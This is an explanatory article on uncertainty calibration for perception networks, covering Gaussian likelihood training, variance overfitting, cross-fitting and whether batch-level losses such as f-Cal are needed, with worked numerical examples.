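# Calibrating the uncertainty of perception networks: per-example losses and batch-level distribution matching

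## What calibrated uncertainty means for a perception network

A perception network is a neural network that turns raw sensor data from a car or robot into measurements of the surroundings, such as the edges of a box around a pedestrian or the distance to the surface shown at each pixel of an image. Many of these networks also output an uncertainty for each measurement. This uncertainty is calibrated if it agrees with the errors that actually occur, so that intervals given a 90% probability of containing the true value do contain it about 90% of the time.

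A network's predicted uncertainty often agrees poorly with its observed errors. Kuleshov and Deshpande (2022), in *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation*, give the example of a time-series forecasting network whose 90% intervals miss half of the points. Bhatt, Mani and colleagues (2021), in *f-Cal*, propose that such failures in robot perception arise because the usual training losses constrain each example separately, whereas calibration is a property of many examples together. Whether this explanation is right depends a good deal on how calibration is defined and on what the network outputs.

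### A mean and a variance for each output

An ordinary object detector outputs one number for each edge of a box, and an ordinary depth network outputs one for each pixel. To make either probabilistic, designers assume a family of distributions for the output, usually the Gaussian, and add a layer that outputs the missing parameter. With a Gaussian, each edge or pixel gets a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, which define the network's predictive distribution for that output. Feng, Harakeh and colleagues (2020), in *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, call this direct modelling. It is popular partly because it takes little computation, since a single pass through the network yields both parameters.

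A variance must be positive, but a layer's raw output can be any number. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, solve this by having the network output $\log\sigma^2$, which also avoids a division by zero in training. For their object detector, Bhatt and colleagues instead pass the raw output through an S-shaped function bounded by 0 and 50. They also describe a box by two opposite corners rather than by its centre, width and height, so that only linear steps lie between the network's output and the final box, and a Gaussian stays Gaussian under linear steps. For depth, they add a second decoder that outputs a standard deviation for every pixel. Most detectors treat the box variables as independent. This is simple, but Feng and colleagues warn in their review that it ignores correlations and may misrepresent the uncertainty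 of partly hidden objects.

The training data contain labels for the edge or the depth but not for the variance, so the network learns $\sigma$ only indirectly, through a loss that falls as the predicted distributions assign more probability to the labels. Kendall and Gal present this as a convenience, since nobody has to supply "uncertainty labels". In *Can We Trust You?*, Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2019) added variance outputs to a detector for laser scans (LiDAR). They conclude that, without labels for the variance, the loss does not guarantee that the variances are calibrated.

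### Noise in the data and ignorance in the model

A variance from a single output layer describes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data and would remain even with more training data. It is high for camera images taken at night and for distant cars that reflect only a few laser points. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, for instance when the training set lacked a type of vehicle, and more data could reduce it.

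To estimate the epistemic part, engineers run several versions of the network on the same input and look at how far their means disagree. The versions can be separately trained copies (an ensemble) or one network with random units switched off on each run (Monte Carlo dropout). With $T$ versions and an average mean $\bar\mu$, the total variance is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sigma_t^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\mu_t-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

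Kendall and Gal checked that the two parts behave as their definitions suggest. They trained a depth network on a quarter, a half and all of Make3D, a set of photographs with laser-measured depths. The average epistemic variance on the test images fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while the aleatoric variance stayed close to 0.5. When they ran the fully trained network on indoor images from another dataset, epistemic variance rose to 4.87 but aleatoric variance hardly changed, so the aleatoric output alone would not have shown that the images were unfamiliar. Their results also suggest that the split is imperfect, because a network with only one of the two kinds of uncertainty uses it to compensate, where it can, for the missing one.

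Bhatt and colleagues deal only with aleatoric uncertainty, and assume a reasonably well-trained network on familiar kinds of data. But the observable error, the label minus $\mu$, includes the network's own mistakes as well as the label noise. A $\sigma$ that perfectly captured only the noise would therefore still be too small for the errors of an imperfect network. *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) makes the related point that developers often intend a stated uncertainty to cover model error too.

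### Standardised residuals

An error of one metre means something different when the network stated $\sigma = 0.2$ m than when it stated $\sigma = 2$ m. Dividing by the stated standard deviation puts all errors on one scale:

$$z = \frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

If the stated Gaussian is correct, this standardised residual follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, whatever $\mu$ and $\sigma$ happened to be. The mean squared z over $N$ examples,

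$$m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i^2,$$

should therefore be close to 1, which is the target value that *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (2024) gives for this statistic. Take a camera-based detector whose distance errors have a standard deviation of 1.0 m but which states 0.5 m. Its residuals are twice as large as they should be, and $m = 4$. A network with $m$ above 1 is overconfident overall, and one with $m$ below 1 is underconfident.

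Comparing the mean squared error with the mean stated variance is a weaker check than averaging their per-pixel ratio, $m$, because it ignores which error belongs to which stated uncertainty, as *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification* explains. Suppose that half of the pixels have errors of about 1 m and half of about 3 m, and that the network states an uncertainty of 3 m for the first half and 1 m for the second. The mean squared error and the mean stated variance are both about 5 m², but $m = (1/9 + 9)/2 \approx 4.6$ instead of 1.

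### One label per image

The uncertainty of a traditional sensor is easy to measure. An engineer holds the input fixed at a known value, such as a target exactly 20 m away, records many readings and fits a distribution to them. The spread of the readings is the sensor's noise.

For a network that takes an image as input, the analogous experiment, as Bhatt and colleagues describe it, would be to ask many people to label the same image and compare the spread of their labels with the stated distribution. Nobody can afford to do this for a whole dataset, and because the noise varies with the input, checking a few images would not show whether the stated distributions are right for the rest. So there is one label per image, or one per pixel, and a single label contains almost no information about spread. Suppose a label gives $z = 2$. The stated $\sigma$ could easily be either correct or half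 its proper size, since a residual at least that large occurs about 5% of the time in the first case and about 32% in the second.

With a thousand labels from different images, $m$ will fall within about 0.09 of 1 in 95% of samples if the stated distributions are correct and the residuals are independent, while $m$ will be near 4 for the overconfident camera. Evidence about calibration therefore has to come from pooling residuals. They can be pooled once they are standardised, because residuals from a foggy street and a sunny one should then follow the same distribution even though the two values of $\sigma$ differ. This argument applies to checking a network and does not establish that the training loss must pool examples as well, which is the further claim behind f-Cal.

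### Calibration in the strict sense and on average

Pooling raises the question of which cases to pool. The strict answer is to pool only those in which the network stated the same distribution. Write $s$ for the stated density. Definition 1 in *f-Cal* counts a network as calibrated if and only if

$$P(Y \le y \mid s) = \int_{-\infty}^{y} s(y')\,dy' \quad \text{for every } y.$$

Across all cases in which the network predicted a mean of 20 m and a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the true distances should follow a Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation, and the same should hold for every other pair of values. Song, Diethe and colleagues (2019) introduced this definition for regression in *Distribution Calibration for Regression* and called it distribution calibration. Statisticians know it as auto-calibration, and Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, describe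 it as the strongest notion of calibration that refers only to the forecast and the outcome.

Calibration is still a weaker requirement than the one in the thought experiment with many labellers, because it conditions on the predicted distribution rather than on the image. A calibrated network can predict the same distribution for two kinds of scene, one noisier than the other, even if that distribution is correct only for the mixture of both.

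The strict definition is also hard to check. Song and colleagues note that for each stated pair $(\mu, \sigma)$ one normally observes a single target value, so the one-label problem comes back in another form. Most practical checks therefore settle for marginal calibration, which is agreement on average over all cases. Errors in different groups can then cancel. A detector whose 90% intervals contain the truth for every nearby car and for only four in five distant cars, with equal numbers of each, has a coverage of exactly 90% overall. Song and colleagues prove that calibration in the strict sense implies that all the stated quantiles are right on average, and point out that the reverse does not hold. (The forecasting literature has a second meaning for "marginal calibration": Resin and colleagues use the term when the average of all the stated distributions equals the overall distribution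 of the outcomes.)

The standard tool for checking agreement on average is the probability integral transform. Let $F$ be the stated cumulative distribution function, which gives for each value the stated probability that the outcome lies at or below it. Evaluate it at the outcome that occurred:

$$u = F(y).$$

If $y$ comes from $F$, and $F$ is continuous, then $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. When $F$ is strictly increasing, this is because $u \le p$ exactly when $y$ is at or below the stated $p$-quantile, which happens with probability $p$ if $F$ is correct. For a Gaussian, $u = \Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so $u$ is uniform exactly when $z$ is standard normal. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) uses the term probabilistic calibration for the uniformity of $u$.

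To apply the test, one computes $u$ for many pairs of forecast and outcome and compares the histogram of these values with a flat line. If the forecasts are overconfident, the values cluster at both ends. For the camera that states 0.5 m instead of 1.0 m, about 33% of the values would fall below 0.025 or above 0.975, compared with 5% under calibration. Underconfidence produces a hump in the middle, and a systematic bias tilts the histogram to one side. The histogram gives more information than $m$, which depends only on the size of the residuals and not on the shape of their distribution. But the histogram is also an aggregate, and *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) cautions that it does not establish whether individual forecasts are conditionally calibrated.

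### Sharpness and consistency

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. A depth network that ignores its input and predicts the distribution of all depths in the dataset for every pixel is useless, yet it satisfies even the strict definition of calibration on test data of the same kind. Kuleshov and Deshpande make the same point with a classifier that always outputs the overall frequency of a class. Such forecasts lack sharpness, the narrowness of the predicted distributions. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, not on the outcomes, so a network can be very sharp and still be wrong. Forecasters usually aim for the sharpest distributions that are still calibrated.

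Roboticists often ask only for consistency, which is more lenient than calibration. A network is consistent if its intervals are wide enough, so that a stated 90% interval contains the truth at least 90% of the time. Only overconfidence violates this condition. Bhatt and colleagues stress that it is one-sided, because inflating $\sigma$ can always satisfy it, but the resulting numbers can no longer be used as probabilities.

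### What overconfidence costs when sensors are combined

The stated $\sigma$ matters most when another component uses it to decide how far to trust the measurement. Sensor fusion is the simplest case. Suppose a camera and a radar both measure the distance to a car, with independent and unbiased errors. The standard rule weights each measurement by the inverse of its stated variance:

$$\hat y = \frac{y_1/\sigma_1^2 + y_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{fused}}^2 = \frac{1}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}.$$

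When the variances are correct, no other weighted average has a smaller expected squared error. In this example, the radar has a true error of 0.5 m and reports it correctly. The camera from before has a true error of 1.0 m.

| Estimate | Weight on camera | Stated error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar alone | 0 | 0.50 m | 0.50 m |
| Fused, camera states 0.5 m | 0.50 | 0.35 m | 0.56 m |
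| Fused, camera states 1.0 m (correct) | 0.20 | 0.45 m | 0.45 m |
| Fused, camera states 3.0 m | 0.03 | 0.49 m | 0.49 m |

With the overconfident camera, the fusion rule gives both sensors equal weight. The fused estimate has an actual error of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 1.0^2 + 0.25 \times 0.5^2} \approx 0.56$ m, which is worse than the radar alone, although the stated error has fallen to 0.35 m. With the right weights, adding the camera would have reduced the actual error to 0.45 m. The last row shows an underconfident camera, which is consistent but not calibrated. Here the fusion rule ignores nearly all of the camera's information, but the result is no worse than the radar alone, and its stated error is about right. In this example, overconfidence is much more harmful than underconfidence.

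The error also affects components that use the fused estimate. A planner might keep clear of the fused 95% interval, about 0.69 m to either side of the estimate, but the car would be outside that interval more than one time in five. A Kalman filter, the usual algorithm for tracking objects over time, repeats this weighting with every new measurement and uses its previous fused estimate as one of the inputs. A variance that is too small in one frame therefore distorts the weights in the next.

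## How likelihood training makes the stated variance too small

Networks are usually trained to output variances by minimising the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the labels, which *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) describes as the de facto standard. A known side effect is variances that are too small, like those of the camera in the fusion example. Minimising the NLL would lead to the right variance with unlimited data, but the problem arises when a network learns the mean and the variance from the same limited set of labels.

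### The loss and its gradients

A Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ has the density

$$p(y) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}\exp\left(-\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives the loss for one example:

$$\ell = \frac12\log\sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac12\log 2\pi.$$

The training loss is the average of $\ell$ over all box edges or pixels. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models* (2025) uses it for depth networks, and Feng and colleagues for their LiDAR detector, in both cases without the constant. The second term is half the squared standardised residual and falls as $\sigma$ grows, while the first term rises, so inflating the variance does not pay indefinitely. The gradients are

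$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu-y}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \sigma^2} = \frac{\sigma^2-(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^4}.$$

The second gradient is zero when $\sigma^2 = (y-\mu)^2$, so the best variance for a single example is that example's own squared error. Substituting this back into the loss leaves $\log|y-\mu| + \tfrac12$ plus the constant, which decreases without bound as the error goes to zero. Ignoring the constant, the loss is 0.5 for an error of 1 m, −1.8 for 10 cm and −4.1 for 1 cm, and every tenfold reduction in error lowers it by another 2.3. A squared-error loss cannot go below zero, so reducing the error from 1 cm to zero barely changes it.

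### The minimum with unlimited data

If there are many labels for the same input, one variance cannot match every squared error. Suppose that the labels at input $x$ have a true mean $\mu^*(x)$ and a noise variance $v(x)$. Up to the constant, the expected loss is

$$\frac12\log\sigma^2 + \frac{v(x) + (\mu-\mu^*(x))^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

This is lowest at $\mu = \mu^*(x)$ for any $\sigma$, and the best variance is then $\sigma^2 = v(x)$. A network flexible enough to express both functions would therefore learn the correct mean and variance for every input. If the network cannot fit the true mean, the best variance is $v(x)$ plus the squared error of the mean, so the stated variance includes both model error and label noise.

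This result depends on the logarithm in the loss. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) describes a model of robot dynamics whose implemented loss lacks it. That loss draws a sample from the predicted Gaussian and penalises the squared distance between the sample and the label. The expected penalty is $(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2$, which is lowest at $\sigma = 0$ whatever the mean. On synthetic data with known noise, the model's predicted noise was 22 times too small. The same output layer trained with a likelihood loss recovered the noise level almost exactly (a ratio of 0.98). A collapsed variance can therefore have a simpler cause than likelihood training, so the first thing to check is the loss in the code.

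### What changes when the labels are limited

A perception dataset usually has one label per image or pixel, and training passes over it many times. A large network can fit nearly all of these labels, including their noise, and the total training loss then has no lower bound. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, call this variance overfitting. Once a training residual is close to zero, the gradient with respect to $\sigma^2$ is about $1/(2\sigma^2)$. It is positive, so gradient descent reduces the variance, and the gradient grows as the variance shrinks. If the network outputs $\log\sigma^2$, as Kendall and Gal recommend, the gradient with respect to that output is a constant one half, which still reduces the variance.

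Regularisation can prevent the collapse, but it has to act on both the mean and the variance. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, prove this for an idealised model in which the mean and the inverse variance can be any smooth functions of the input, subject to penalties on how sharply they vary. Without penalties, the loss has no finite minimum. Penalising only the variance function lets the mean pass through all the labels while the variance shrinks everywhere. Penalising only the mean still lets it match some labels, and the variance can collapse there.

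Penalising both leaves a fairly narrow range of useful settings. An earlier version of this work, *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2023), reports that even a very small penalty on the mean can make a constant prediction preferable, leaving the variance to account for all the variation in the targets. Wong-Toi and colleagues tested their theory on synthetic, tabular and climate-simulation data, so the useful range for a detector is unclear.

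In practice, engineers stop training long before the variance reaches zero, usually when the likelihood on a validation set stops improving. Regier (2026), in *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation*, points out that this stopping rule determines the scale of the variance. That scale may be wrong, because by then the mean has already fitted some of the noise in the labels.

### How far training residuals understate new errors

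There is an exact expression for the size of this effect. Let $\hat\mu_i$ be the fitted mean at training input $i$, let $y_i$ be the training label, and let $y_i'$ be a fresh label at the same input. Regier, following a standard result in statistics, shows that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_i'-\hat\mu_i)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(y_i-\hat\mu_i)^2\big] = 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(y_i,\hat\mu_i),$$

where the averages run over repeated draws of the training labels at the same inputs.

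To derive it, let $u_i$ be the noise in the training label and $e_i = \hat\mu_i - \mu^*(x_i)$ the error of the fitted mean. The squared residual is $u_i^2 - 2u_ie_i + e_i^2$ for the training label and $u_i'^2 - 2u_i'e_i + e_i^2$ for a fresh label with noise $u_i'$. The noises $u_i$ and $u_i'$ have the same variance, and $u_i'e_i$ averages to zero because the fresh label was not used in the fit. Subtracting the expected training residual from the expected fresh one therefore leaves $2\,\mathbb{E}[u_ie_i]$, which is twice the covariance.

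The covariance measures how closely the fitted mean follows the noise in its own label. If raising one label by 10 cm and refitting a linear model raises the prediction at that input by 4 cm, the covariance is 0.4 times the noise variance. On average, the squared training residual is then smaller than the squared error on a fresh label by twice that amount, 0.8 times the noise variance.

This result holds for any procedure that computes the mean from the training labels, including one that minimises a batch-level loss. Pooling residuals over a batch of training examples does not by itself eliminate the gap, because the pooled residuals are all too small on average. The formula covers only fresh labels at the training inputs, and errors on new images can be larger still.

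Linear regression shows how large the effect can become. Suppose we fit a least-squares model with $p$ parameters to $n$ labels, all with noise variance $v$. Suppose also that the model can express the true mean and states one variance for all examples. The average covariance is then $vp/n$. The NLL is lowest when the stated variance equals the mean squared training residual, whose expected value is $v(1-p/n)$. The expected squared error on fresh labels is $v(1+p/n)$.

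| Parameters per label | Stated variance | Squared error on fresh labels | $m$ | Coverage of nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 $v$ | 1.01 $v$ | 1.02 | 95% |
| 0.10 | 0.90 $v$ | 1.10 $v$ | 1.22 | 92% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 $v$ | 1.25 $v$ | 1.67 | 87% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 $v$ | 1.50 $v$ | 3.00 | 74% |
| 0.90 | 0.10 $v$ | 1.90 $v$ | 19.0 | 35% |

With 500 parameters and 1,000 labels, the stated variance is $0.5v$ and the mean squared error is $1.5v$, so $m = 3$. The root-mean-square error is therefore $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$ times the stated standard deviation. A nominal 95% interval extends 1.96 stated standard deviations to either side, or 1.13 actual ones, so it contains about 74% of fresh labels if the errors are Gaussian with equal spread. Even a model that stated the true noise variance $v$ would have $m = 1.5$, because of the error in the fitted mean.

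Counting parameters does not extend these figures to deep networks. A deep network may have many more parameters than labels and still predict well, because its architecture and the path of the optimiser limit how closely the predicted mean fits the label noise. The average covariance matters instead, but it is hard to observe directly. Comparing residuals on training and held-out labels gives an estimate of the gap.

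### Cross-fitting

The covariance is zero if the mean for each example comes from a network that never saw that example's label. Regier built a training procedure on this principle and tested it in simulation-based inference, where a simulator turns unknown quantities into observable data and a network trained on simulated pairs infers the quantities from the data. With a Gaussian output, this is the same kind of regression as predicting a depth and its variance, but Regier did not test the procedure on object detection or depth estimation.

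The procedure, called cross-fitting, divides the training set into ten parts. Ten networks learn the mean with a squared-error loss, each training on nine parts and predicting the labels in the remaining one, which is different for each network. This yields one held-out residual for every training example. An eleventh network learns the distribution of these residuals with the NLL. For a new input, the system combines the mean from one of the first ten networks with the residual distribution from the eleventh. A Gaussian fit at its optimum has $m = 1$ on the residuals used to fit it, and because these residuals are as large as those on new data, $m$ should stay near 1 on test data.

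Regier compared this with standard training, in which one network learns everything at once and training stops at the best validation likelihood. The comparison used three synthetic problems and one closer to vision, in which a network reconstructs a 16 × 16 picture of a distant source from a 64 × 64 simulated image distorted by a gravitational lens. Each problem had 10,000 training pairs. Some networks output a Gaussian and others a normalising flow, which can represent non-Gaussian distributions.

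| Problem | Output | $m$, standard training | $m$, cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 unknowns with Gaussian noise | Gaussian | 1.095 | 0.994 |
| | Flow | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Funnel: spread varies by orders of magnitude | Gaussian | 1.505 | 1.007 |
| | Flow | 0.995 | 1.068 |
| Mixture of two Gaussian components | Gaussian | 1.007 | 0.994 |
| | Flow | 0.815 | 1.001 |
| Gravitational lens | Flow | 1.196 | 1.025 |

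Standard training was clearly overconfident in three of the seven cases, with $m$ reaching 1.505, but $m$ was close to 1 in three others, and the remaining case was underconfident. Likelihood training therefore does not always produce overconfidence on new data. However, $m$ could also be near 1 when the fit was poor. For the funnel problem with a flow, standard training had $m = 0.995$, but the squared error of its mean was 0.242, against 0.045 for cross-fitting. Cross-fitting had the higher test likelihood in every row. Its calibration on the funnel problem was imperfect, though, and $m$ rose to 1.154 when Regier averaged ten mean networks for each part of the data.

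One training run on the first problem shows how the stopping rule produces this compromise. The held-out error of the mean improved until epoch 337, while calibration steadily worsened. Validation likelihood was best at epoch 278, when the mean could still improve but the variance was already too small.

Regier isolated the cause more directly with an ablation that kept the division into ten parts but computed each label's residual with mean networks that had trained on that label. For Gaussian outputs on the first problem, $m$ rose from 0.993 to 1.150, while the squared error of the mean stayed at 0.212. Since the means were equally good, the rise in $m$ came from using residuals that were too small.

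The advantage of cross-fitting depended on the amount of data and the number of unknowns. On the first problem, cross-fitting with three mean networks per part improved the test log-likelihood by about 64 with 1,000 training pairs, but by only 1.2 with 100,000. With two unknowns instead of 200, there was no advantage. The problem also doesn't arise if the simulator is fast enough to supply new pairs at every training step. Perception datasets are finite and training reuses them, so the same problem can arise there, but its size can't be predicted from Regier's results. Cross-fitting also takes longer to train. On the lens problem, training took 447 seconds with the standard method and about 3,600 with cross-fitting, and a similar increase would be expensive for a large detector.

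### Losses designed for a different fault

Several researchers have modified the NLL to make joint training of the mean and variance more reliable. Seitzer and colleagues proposed the best known modification, β-NLL, to address poor mean predictions. They mention overconfident variances as a separate issue for which others had already proposed remedies.

The fault they describe comes from the factor $1/\sigma^2$ in the gradient for $\mu$. Where the network fits badly early in training, it predicts a large variance, which weakens the gradient where the mean most needs to improve. If the predicted variance equals the squared error, the gradient's magnitude is one over the error, so a pixel with an error of 10 cm produces a gradient ten times as large as one with an error of 1 m. Seitzer and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a sine curve and very little noise. With a squared-error loss,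 the network reached the best fit after about $10^5$ updates, but with the NLL it was still far off after $10^7$.

β-NLL multiplies each example's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$ and treats this factor as a constant when computing gradients. The gradients become

$$\frac{\mu-y}{\sigma^{2-2\beta}} \quad\text{for } \mu, \qquad \frac{\sigma^2-(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^{4-2\beta}} \quad\text{for } \sigma^2.$$

With $\beta = 0$ this is the ordinary NLL, and with $\beta = 1$ the mean receives the same gradient as under squared error. Seitzer and colleagues recommend starting with $\beta = 0.5$. The numerator of the variance gradient is the same for every $\beta$, so the variance still moves towards the squared training residual.

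Stop-gradient losses follow a similar idea. In the version Regier tested, the mean learns from a squared-error term and the NLL treats the mean as a constant, so errors in the variance cannot distort the mean's gradient. The variance again learns from training residuals. Bhatt and colleagues tried a variant for detection that freezes the mean and trains only the variance output. This variant has the same weakness if it reuses the labels that trained the mean.

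Regier's results agree with this reasoning. On the first synthetic problem with Gaussian outputs, $m$ was 1.095 with the ordinary NLL, 1.082 with β-NLL and 1.090 with the stop-gradient loss. The comparison covers only one problem, and Regier had tuned the settings for the ordinary NLL.

Seitzer and colleagues also tried β-NLL on depth estimation, using NYUv2, a dataset of indoor images with measured depths. With $\beta = 0.5$, the root mean squared error fell slightly, from 0.385 to 0.379, but the log-likelihood worsened from −4.52 to −7.50. If these are averages per pixel with depths in metres, a network that predicted a $\sigma$ of 0.385 m for every pixel would have scored about −0.5. Both networks scored much worse, most plausibly because they predicted a very small $\sigma$ for some pixels with large errors.

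Jordahn and colleagues question how common the fault that motivated β-NLL is. In their experiments, several existing methods produced good means if training continued until the mean had converged. They suspect that other researchers stopped training too early because they monitored the validation likelihood. The run in which Regier's stopping rule selected epoch 278 instead of 337 is consistent with this. But early stopping cannot explain the sine curve result, where training with the NLL failed even after a hundred times as many updates as squared error needed.

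Other losses pull the stated uncertainty directly towards the observed error. Feng and colleagues add a penalty on the difference between $\sigma^2$ and $(y-\mu)^2$. *Likelihood Annealing* (Upadhyay, Kim and colleagues, 2023) adds the term $(\sigma-|y-\mu|)^2$ and reduces its weight as training proceeds. Both penalties use training residuals, so they don't account for the gap between training errors and errors on new data. Used alone, the second penalty would also lead to $m \approx 1.57$ even with unlimited data, because its average over Gaussian errors is lowest when $\sigma$ equals the mean absolute error, which is about 0.80 standard deviations. The NLL, which dominates later in training, can correct this bias.

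### Signs of overfitted variance in vision networks

Feng and colleagues' LiDAR detector behaved much like Regier's network during training. They trained it on cars from the KITTI driving dataset, first for 45 epochs without variances and then for another 100 with the NLL. On validation data, the squared error of the predicted lateral position kept falling, but the calibration error tended to rise after epoch 65.

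Feng and colleagues describe most of the box variables as underconfident at low confidence levels and overconfident at high ones. Their plots use one-sided quantiles, and a $\sigma$ that is too small everywhere produces this pattern in such plots, because more than 10% of the labels fall below the stated 10% quantile and fewer than 90% fall below the stated 90% quantile. The result is consistent with overfitted variances, but Feng and colleagues did not compare training residuals with held-out ones, which would have tested the mechanism.

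More recently, Jordahn and colleagues trained models on tasks that included molecular and tabular problems and predicting a person's age from a photograph. They stopped training when the mean was most accurate on held-out data. Without a correction from held-out data, the jointly trained variances shrank to nearly zero and the test likelihoods were extremely poor. This failure is much more severe than an $m$ of 1.1 or 1.5. The stopping rule probably explains part of the difference, because a rule based on the likelihood stops training before the variance collapses completely.

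The collapsed variances had the wrong scale, but they often still ranked the examples correctly by uncertainty. On the age task, Jordahn and colleagues multiplied all of the jointly trained network's variances by one factor, chosen on held-out data, which gave an average test NLL of 3.37. Their method, which keeps the mean fixed and learns the variance from held-out residuals, reached 3.25.

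## Does calibration require constraints across many examples?

If Bhatt and colleagues are right that no loss computed on individual samples can achieve calibration, better stopping rules and held-out residuals cannot fix a network's overconfidence while its loss is a sum of per-example terms.

### The case for a batch-level loss

Bhatt and colleagues start from the pooled standardised residuals, which should follow a standard normal distribution. Each term of the NLL contains only one residual, so no term depends on whether the pooled residuals follow that distribution.

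The argument is strongest for very large networks, because they can minimise each term almost separately. Suppose the means are fixed and the network can assign any variance to any training example. The best variance for each example is its squared error, so every $z_i$ becomes $+1$ or $-1$. This solution minimises the training loss and has $m = 1$, but the residuals are far from Gaussian. A nominal 50% interval contains none of the training labels, and a nominal 95% interval contains all of them. A loss that compared the pooled residuals with a Gaussian would penalise this solution.

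### Evidence from one outcome and training on many

One outcome cannot show whether a stated distribution is right, but the argument's conclusion, that a sum of per-example terms cannot produce calibration, does not follow from this. Training minimises the sum, and the minimum can depend on all the examples even if each term depends on only one.

Averages are the simplest case. The average depth in a dataset cannot be computed from a single label. Each term $(y_i-a)^2$ contains only one label, but the value of $a$ that minimises the sum of these terms is exactly the average of all the labels. The single variance in the linear regression example was also a statistic of the whole training set.

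### The likelihood loss with unlimited data

The NLL is a proper score, which means that its expected value is lowest when the stated distribution is the true one. This leads to calibration even in the strict sense. Collect all the cases in which the network stated the density $s$, and let $g$ be the distribution of the outcomes in those cases. The average loss over them is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim g}[-\log s(y)] = H(g) + \mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,s).$$

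The entropy $H(g)$ does not depend on the network's prediction. The KL divergence is positive unless the two distributions are equal, so if $s$ differs from $g$, replacing $s$ with $g$ wherever it occurs lowers the average loss by $\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,s)$. When no such replacement can lower the loss, every predicted distribution matches its outcomes, as Definition 1 in *f-Cal* requires. For the camera with a predicted $\sigma$ of 0.5 m instead of 1.0 m, doubling $\sigma$ would lower the loss by about 0.81 per measurement.

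This works as long as the network cannot improve its loss by adjusting its own outputs, even if it does not extract all the information in the image. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, prove a version of this for predicted probabilities. If post-processing the predictions with functions that do not change too abruptly cannot reduce a proper loss by much, the predictor is close to calibrated. Conversely, if a predictor is nearly calibrated, such post-processing can reduce the loss only slightly. They think well-trained deep networks plausibly meet this condition, which would explain why minimising a proper loss is enough to calibrate them. Their theorem does not cover Gaussian regression, but the calculation above follows the same logic.

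A Gaussian output restricts the possible replacements. If $g$ is not Gaussian, the network can at best match its mean and variance, which gives a distribution with the right scale but the wrong shape.

### The mean squared z on the training set

With a finite training set, there is an exact result about the overall scale. Take any trained network and multiply all its variances by the same factor $c$, leaving the means alone. Each $z_i^2$ is divided by $c$, so the average training loss becomes

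$$\frac12\left(\log c + \frac{m}{c}\right) + \text{constant}.$$

Its derivative with respect to $c$ is $\tfrac12(1/c - m/c^2)$, which is zero only at the minimum, $c = m$. If $m$ were 1.5, multiplying every variance by 1.5 would lower the loss, so the network could not have been at an optimum. Therefore $m = 1$ at an optimum. Regier proves this as part of the case for cross-fitting. Since $m$ is a statistic of the whole training set, a per-example loss already enforces one of the conditions that Bhatt and colleagues want a batch-level loss to enforce.

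The proof assumes that the loss has a finite optimum and that the network can rescale all its variances together. A network that outputs $\log\sigma^2$ can do this by changing one number, the bias in its last layer. The gradient of the average loss with respect to this bias is $(1-m)/2$. Every training step therefore adjusts the overall scale based on $m$, a batch statistic, even though the loss is a sum of per-example terms.

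The other weights in the last layer add further conditions. Write $\log\sigma^2 = b + \sum_k w_k h_k(x)$, where the $h_k(x)$ are the features that the earlier layers compute from the image. Setting the gradient for each weight to zero gives

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N (1-z_i^2)\,h_k(x_i) = 0 \quad\text{for every } k.$$

If one feature equals 1 for distant cars and 0 for all others, the mean squared z is 1 both among distant cars and overall. A loss that used only the overall value of $m$ would not guarantee a mean of 1 among distant cars.

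In practice these conditions hold only approximately. Weight decay shifts them slightly, and early stopping can end training before the network meets them. The detector of Bhatt and colleagues is also an exception in principle, because its S-shaped output function has an upper bound. But well below that bound the function is almost exponential, so changing the bias still multiplies nearly all the stated values by the same factor.

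### Calibration on training data and on new data

*The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) reports that classifiers were often very well calibrated on their training sets throughout training. If the per-example form of the loss were the problem, they should be miscalibrated even on that data. The paper splits calibration error on test data into the error on the training set and the gap between training and test error. In the experiments, this calibration gap was no larger than the ordinary gap between training and test performance. The paper leaves open how widely the finding about training sets holds.

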